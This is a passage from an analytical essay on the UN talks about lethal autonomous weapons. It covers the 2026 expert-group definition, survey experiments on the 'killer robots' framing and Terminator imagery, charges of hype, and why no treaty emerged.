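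The choice of definition matters for real weapons such as the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone. Russell told the committee that the drone was originally advertised as able to hit human targets autonomously using face recognition. He said Turkey's ambassador told the Geneva talks in May 2023 that it had never been autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was, but Russell had kept copies of the advertisements. If the drone could do what was advertised, it would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition but might be only an automated one under the British definition.

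### The definition of September 2026

The expert group now defines lethal autonomous weapon systems by their function. Paragraph 25 of its final report, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes weapons and technological components that operate together. Together, these must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition does not require learning, unpredictability or an understanding of intent.

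Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair restored the word "identify" to the draft before the 2026 sessions. Some delegations feared that this would narrow the definition, presumably because a person who tells a weapon what to look for has arguably already identified the target. The chair therefore added that a weapon still meets the definition when a human sets the parameters of its targets.

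Shortly before the report's adoption, the chair clarified that the definition applies if users specify a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition therefore covers the tank-hunting weapon. The text appears to be more lenient when the users have themselves picked out a particular formation. The chair also confirmed that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its intended purpose or primary function.

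Britain and France both accepted this report, which either could have blocked. The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records France saying on 3 September that it could live with the revised draft, and Britain calling it clearer and more concise. Neither was commenting on the definition in paragraph 25, because the chair had asked delegations to leave that paragraph aside that day. Their acceptance also does not show that they have dropped their older ideas at home. The group calls its text a working characterisation and leaves room for future changes, and Turkey put on record that it regards the paragraph as merely descriptive.

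The new definition may be too broad, the opposite fault to Britain's. Aurel Sari, who analysed it for EJIL: Talk!, points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a modern military network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is best placed may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Sari argues that a sensor or computer could count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could contribute to an attack. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

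## Did the framing change how the talks were received?

Survey experiments have found that neither the name "killer robots" nor a reminder of the Terminator films changes most people's opinions of autonomous weapons. Critics used the films to belittle campaigners, but with little visible effect on governments. The pictures and the name could also have led diplomats to define the weapons too narrowly. A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that a few military powers opposed one and the consensus rule let them block it.

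### Surveys on the name and the films

Campaigners cite public opinion partly for a legal reason. The Martens Clause, from the 1899 Hague Convention, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the laws of war contain no specific rule. Human Rights Watch relied on it in *Losing Humanity*. The US delegation rejected this use of the clause at the first Geneva meeting in May 2014. According to Wareham, the delegation said the law would then have to change whenever public opinion did, and that "new weapons are often publicly denounced". The appeal to conscience would be weaker still if people opposed the weapons mainly because of films they had seen.

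Charli Carpenter tested that possibility in 2013 with a University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 Americans, conducted by YouGov. About 55% opposed autonomous weapons, according to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later article in the journal Security Studies. Carpenter (2013) found stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military than among the general public. Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops, who presumably get fewer of their ideas about weapons from films than most people do.

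The survey also asked which popular films people had seen, including *The Terminator*. Half the respondents answered this before giving their view of autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. If thinking about the films made the weapons more frightening, those asked about the films first should have been more opposed. Carpenter reported in Good Authority that neither the order of the questions nor having seen the films made a significant difference.

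She also varied the wording, as she explained on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. In one question, she described the weapons to 500 people in dry military language and to the other 500 as "lethal robots". In another, she asked about a campaign for a ban, calling it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for half the respondents and a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" for the other half. The answers barely changed, and a majority supported the campaign under either name.

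With 500 people in each group and opinion fairly evenly divided, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points. The survey therefore makes a large effect unlikely but could have missed a small one. It also tested only a mild reminder, a question about old films. Both groups had lived with the Terminator for nearly thirty years, so the survey could measure the effect of one more mention but not what Americans would think if the films had never existed.

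In 2018, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a fuller analysis, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, which they summarised in Good Authority. They also had a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, half of whom answered the film questions first, and found no overall effect from the name or the reminder. The matching design suggests that they reanalysed the 2013 answers, in which case the 2018 analysis does not independently confirm the first result.

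People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Only the most devoted viewers were more opposed if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition could have other causes, since people who choose to watch many such films may also differ from others in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence that the films themselves mattered, because the researchers controlled the order, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

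Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. Most supporters hoped to save American lives, and according to Good Authority few of them mentioned foreign civilians. These explanations count against the idea that the films were the main cause, though people do not always know where their fears come from.

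### Surveys on usefulness and mistakes

Opinions on autonomous weapons change when researchers tell people how well the weapons work. Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, showed this in his 2016 article *Public Opinion and the Killer Robot Debate*. Among respondents given no extra information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example because they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say these weapons violated the public conscience.

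Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz had tested only conditions favourable to the weapons, with no scenarios in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. She thought he had measured when people would set their consciences aside for practical reasons rather than what their consciences told them. Horowitz (2016) replied that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. Her survey had already established that most people started out opposed, so he had tried to find out how firm that opposition was. He expected opposition to increase in a scenario where the weapons performed badly.

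They agreed that people's answers depend on how a researcher presents the subject. Carpenter's finding that the name "killer robots" did not shift opinion is more informative because claims about military usefulness did shift it. The name was probably a weak influence by comparison. Horowitz used a convenience sample, which did not represent the whole population, so the size of his effects is less certain than their direction.

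*Algorithmic Aversion?* found a similar pattern among 999 Americans. They read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which the commander could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. When the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, support moved quickly towards it. Telling people that an officer would be responsible for any deaths made no clear difference.

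The article suggests that films might still matter, because popular culture may add to a general belief that autonomous machines run out of control. People who believe this will expect more accidents. The experiment varied the risk of accidents but did not test where people's expectations came from. A belief built up over decades might strongly affect opinion even though one more mention of a film does not.

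Most of this research is American, but newer surveys cover other countries. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues summarised an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

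Simple polls outside the United States have also found opposition. An Ipsos poll of 26 countries in December 2018, commissioned by the Campaign, found 61% opposed to autonomous weapons and 22% in favour (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

The largest recent survey found less hostility. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Yet its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The wording may explain part of the contrast with Ipsos, because people may accept a defence system more readily than autonomous weapons in general.

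Jungherr and his co-authors also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did rated the fully autonomous system lower, but the objection made almost no difference to the combined ratings of all six uses. Belief that AI benefits society predicted support much better. The study suggests that worries about "killer robots" are real but do not extend to military AI in general. The researchers left the effects of framing for later studies.

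None of these studies varied the picture. Carpenter and Young changed words and the order of questions, while the other experiments changed facts about the weapons or the enemy. All of them measured support or opposition, which is a poor test of whether a picture misinforms, because readers who imagine a metal skeleton and readers who imagine a small drone may both answer "oppose". In a better experiment, people would read the same report from Geneva with a film still, a photograph of a drone, or no picture, and then describe the weapon under discussion. They could also say how seriously they took the talks.

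### The charge of hype

Before the first meeting took place, commentators accused the campaigners of exploiting science fiction. Gregory McNeal said in Forbes in February 2013 that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify complex questions. Keith Wagstaff of NBC News asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" might hold back technology that could save lives.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the charge at the May 2014 meeting. According to Carpenter, he said the campaigners' position rested on "pathos" and "hype". In Wareham's longer account of the talk, Arkin called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than soldiers and so save civilians. He thought a ban premature, but he supported a moratorium while governments agreed on definitions and found out whether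 the weapons could bring humanitarian benefits.

The replies that Wareham recorded addressed this argument, so the word "hype" had not ended the discussion. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate who attended with the campaigners, asked when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Sierra Leone's delegate asked why Arkin was so optimistic about a machine able to take human life.

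Nils Melzer used the Terminator more directly, in the opening slide of his talk on the law. He warned delegates not to "get carried away with the nightmare picture" and told them to remain objective. He then argued that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal and that existing law was adequate to regulate them. With the film as one extreme, his position looked moderate. But the slide does not seem to have persuaded Germany, which challenged the legal panel's view, or Pakistan, which called the weapon "a killing machine" and said that applying existing law to it was "highly debatable".

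The best-known example came in November 2017, when Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts. According to the Irish news site The Journal, he told reporters, "The robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." He was responding to criticism that the talks were moving too slowly, and added that people should be careful about "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue.

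In the same report, Wareham complained that governments were wasting time while armies and companies spent heavily on the weapons, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that an arms race had already begun. Neither had said that robots were taking over. Gill was responding to a film plot, which was easier than answering a complaint about his timetable. *‘Killer robots’ will start slaughtering people if they’re not banned soon* (Sulleyman, 2017) presented his remark as playing down Walsh's fears, so some readers encountered it as a reply to the argument about the arms race.

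The joke probably did not slow the talks. Gill could not move faster than the most reluctant government would allow, and he also gave a procedural reason for caution, that it would be unwise to rush at that stage. The joke does show that the films gave officials a convenient way to deflect criticism, though they had others.

Carpenter defends the campaigners by arguing that the name won them press attention while they used legal language at the talks. She also says that the speakers who mentioned science fiction in 2014 were supporters of the weapons who wanted to dismiss the campaigners. That is too sweeping, since Brazil and Sierra Leone had also drawn on fiction and legend, and both wanted human control. Her academic article *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading advocates and her attendance at campaign events. Those methods are good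 for learning why campaigners chose their words, but less useful for learning how a sceptical diplomat heard them.

Governments took up the subject quickly. Wareham counted 44 states that spoke publicly about it for the first time in 2013, and the decision to hold talks in Geneva came less than six months after the first UN debate in May. The name "killer robots" may have helped, but the May debate was about a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who used the drier term "lethal autonomous robots". Five states called for a ban at the 2014 meeting, and 22 had done so by November 2017. The campaigners' support grew even if the association with films damaged their credibility, though it might have grown faster under another name.

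One reader of Carpenter's blog made the opposite complaint to McNeal's, that a "comic-book like" name would make the subject easier to belittle and so reduce fear instead of spreading it. Carpenter answered that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. Her survey is better evidence against McNeal's complaint than against the reader's, because it measured opposition to the weapons and not how seriously people took the issue.

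### From film images to definitions

The pictures would have done more damage if they had helped to prevent a treaty. The argument that they did so has three premises:

1. Film images lead diplomats to think of autonomous weapons as intelligent machines of the future.
2. Governments therefore define autonomy so demandingly that existing weapons fall outside the definition.
3. A ban on the weapons that remain then costs a government nothing, or seems premature.

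If all this is true, governments can talk for years about hypothetical machines while continuing to develop simpler, existing weapons.

Some delegates in 2014 had films and legends in mind, as Stephen Townley of the US delegation complained. But the campaigners' legal strategy also directed attention to the future. Speakers at the meeting repeatedly cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons pre-emptively. Anyone who wanted to repeat that success had to describe autonomous weapons as something armies did not yet have. Delegates could therefore have thought of them as future weapons even without the films.

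The link from films to definitions is weaker. No direct evidence shows that France or Britain took its narrow definition from fiction. The United States, where the Terminator films originated, had adopted a much broader one. Diplomats from all these countries knew the same films, so the films can't easily explain why the countries' definitions differed.

A government that wants to keep its weapons also has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, so its opposition may explain the definition rather than the other way around. France doesn't fit this explanation well. It seems unlikely to have wanted to obstruct the talks, since its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, had promoted them in 2013 and chaired the first meeting. French officials may have believed that truly autonomous weapons would be much more advanced than existing ones.

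The evidence supports only one of the two claims in the third premise. Some governments did argue that it was too early to judge. China asked how anyone could determine the legality of weapons that did not yet exist, and Israel said it was difficult to foresee developments 10 to 30 years ahead. It is much less clear that a narrow definition made governments willing to accept a ban because they would give up nothing. Britain said in 2014 that it had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons, yet EU diplomats listed it among the opponents of binding rules in 2026. Britain may have feared that negotiators would widen the definition once they started work on a treaty.

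### Governments that wanted to keep the weapons

Some governments may instead have understood the weapons well enough and wanted them. Israel's 2014 statement is good evidence for this. It described systems that people could limit to a specific territory, target or task, and that could wait for human instructions when a situation was unclear. This is close to a realistic account of a sensor-triggered weapon and has little in common with the Terminator. Israel nevertheless argued that governments should assess systems case by case, and suggested that autonomous weapons might comply with the law better than people because they would be more predictable and unemotional.

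The United States similarly told the same meeting that autonomy in existing systems could improve accuracy and that defensive systems could protect soldiers and civilians. The Czech Republic wanted to keep automated air defence. *Algorithmic Aversion?* likewise attributes the lack of progress in Geneva to a growing division between states interested in the technology's benefits and states worried about its humanitarian effects.

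By November 2026 about 100 states supported binding law, so governments as a whole had not dismissed the subject as science fiction. But under the consensus rule, the states that wanted to keep the weapons could block such law without persuading the rest.

Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested the two explanations. In September the expert group accepted a definition broad enough to cover simple sensor-triggered weapons. If demanding definitions had been the main obstacle to a treaty, opposition should have eased, but two months later Russia and the United States still opposed negotiating one.

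The new definition came late, however. By then, governments had had twelve years to become set in their positions, and armies had learned from the war in Ukraine how useful robotic weapons can be. A clearer definition might have had more effect in 2014, when many governments had no settled policy, but any agreement would still have needed the consent of the United States, Russia and Israel.
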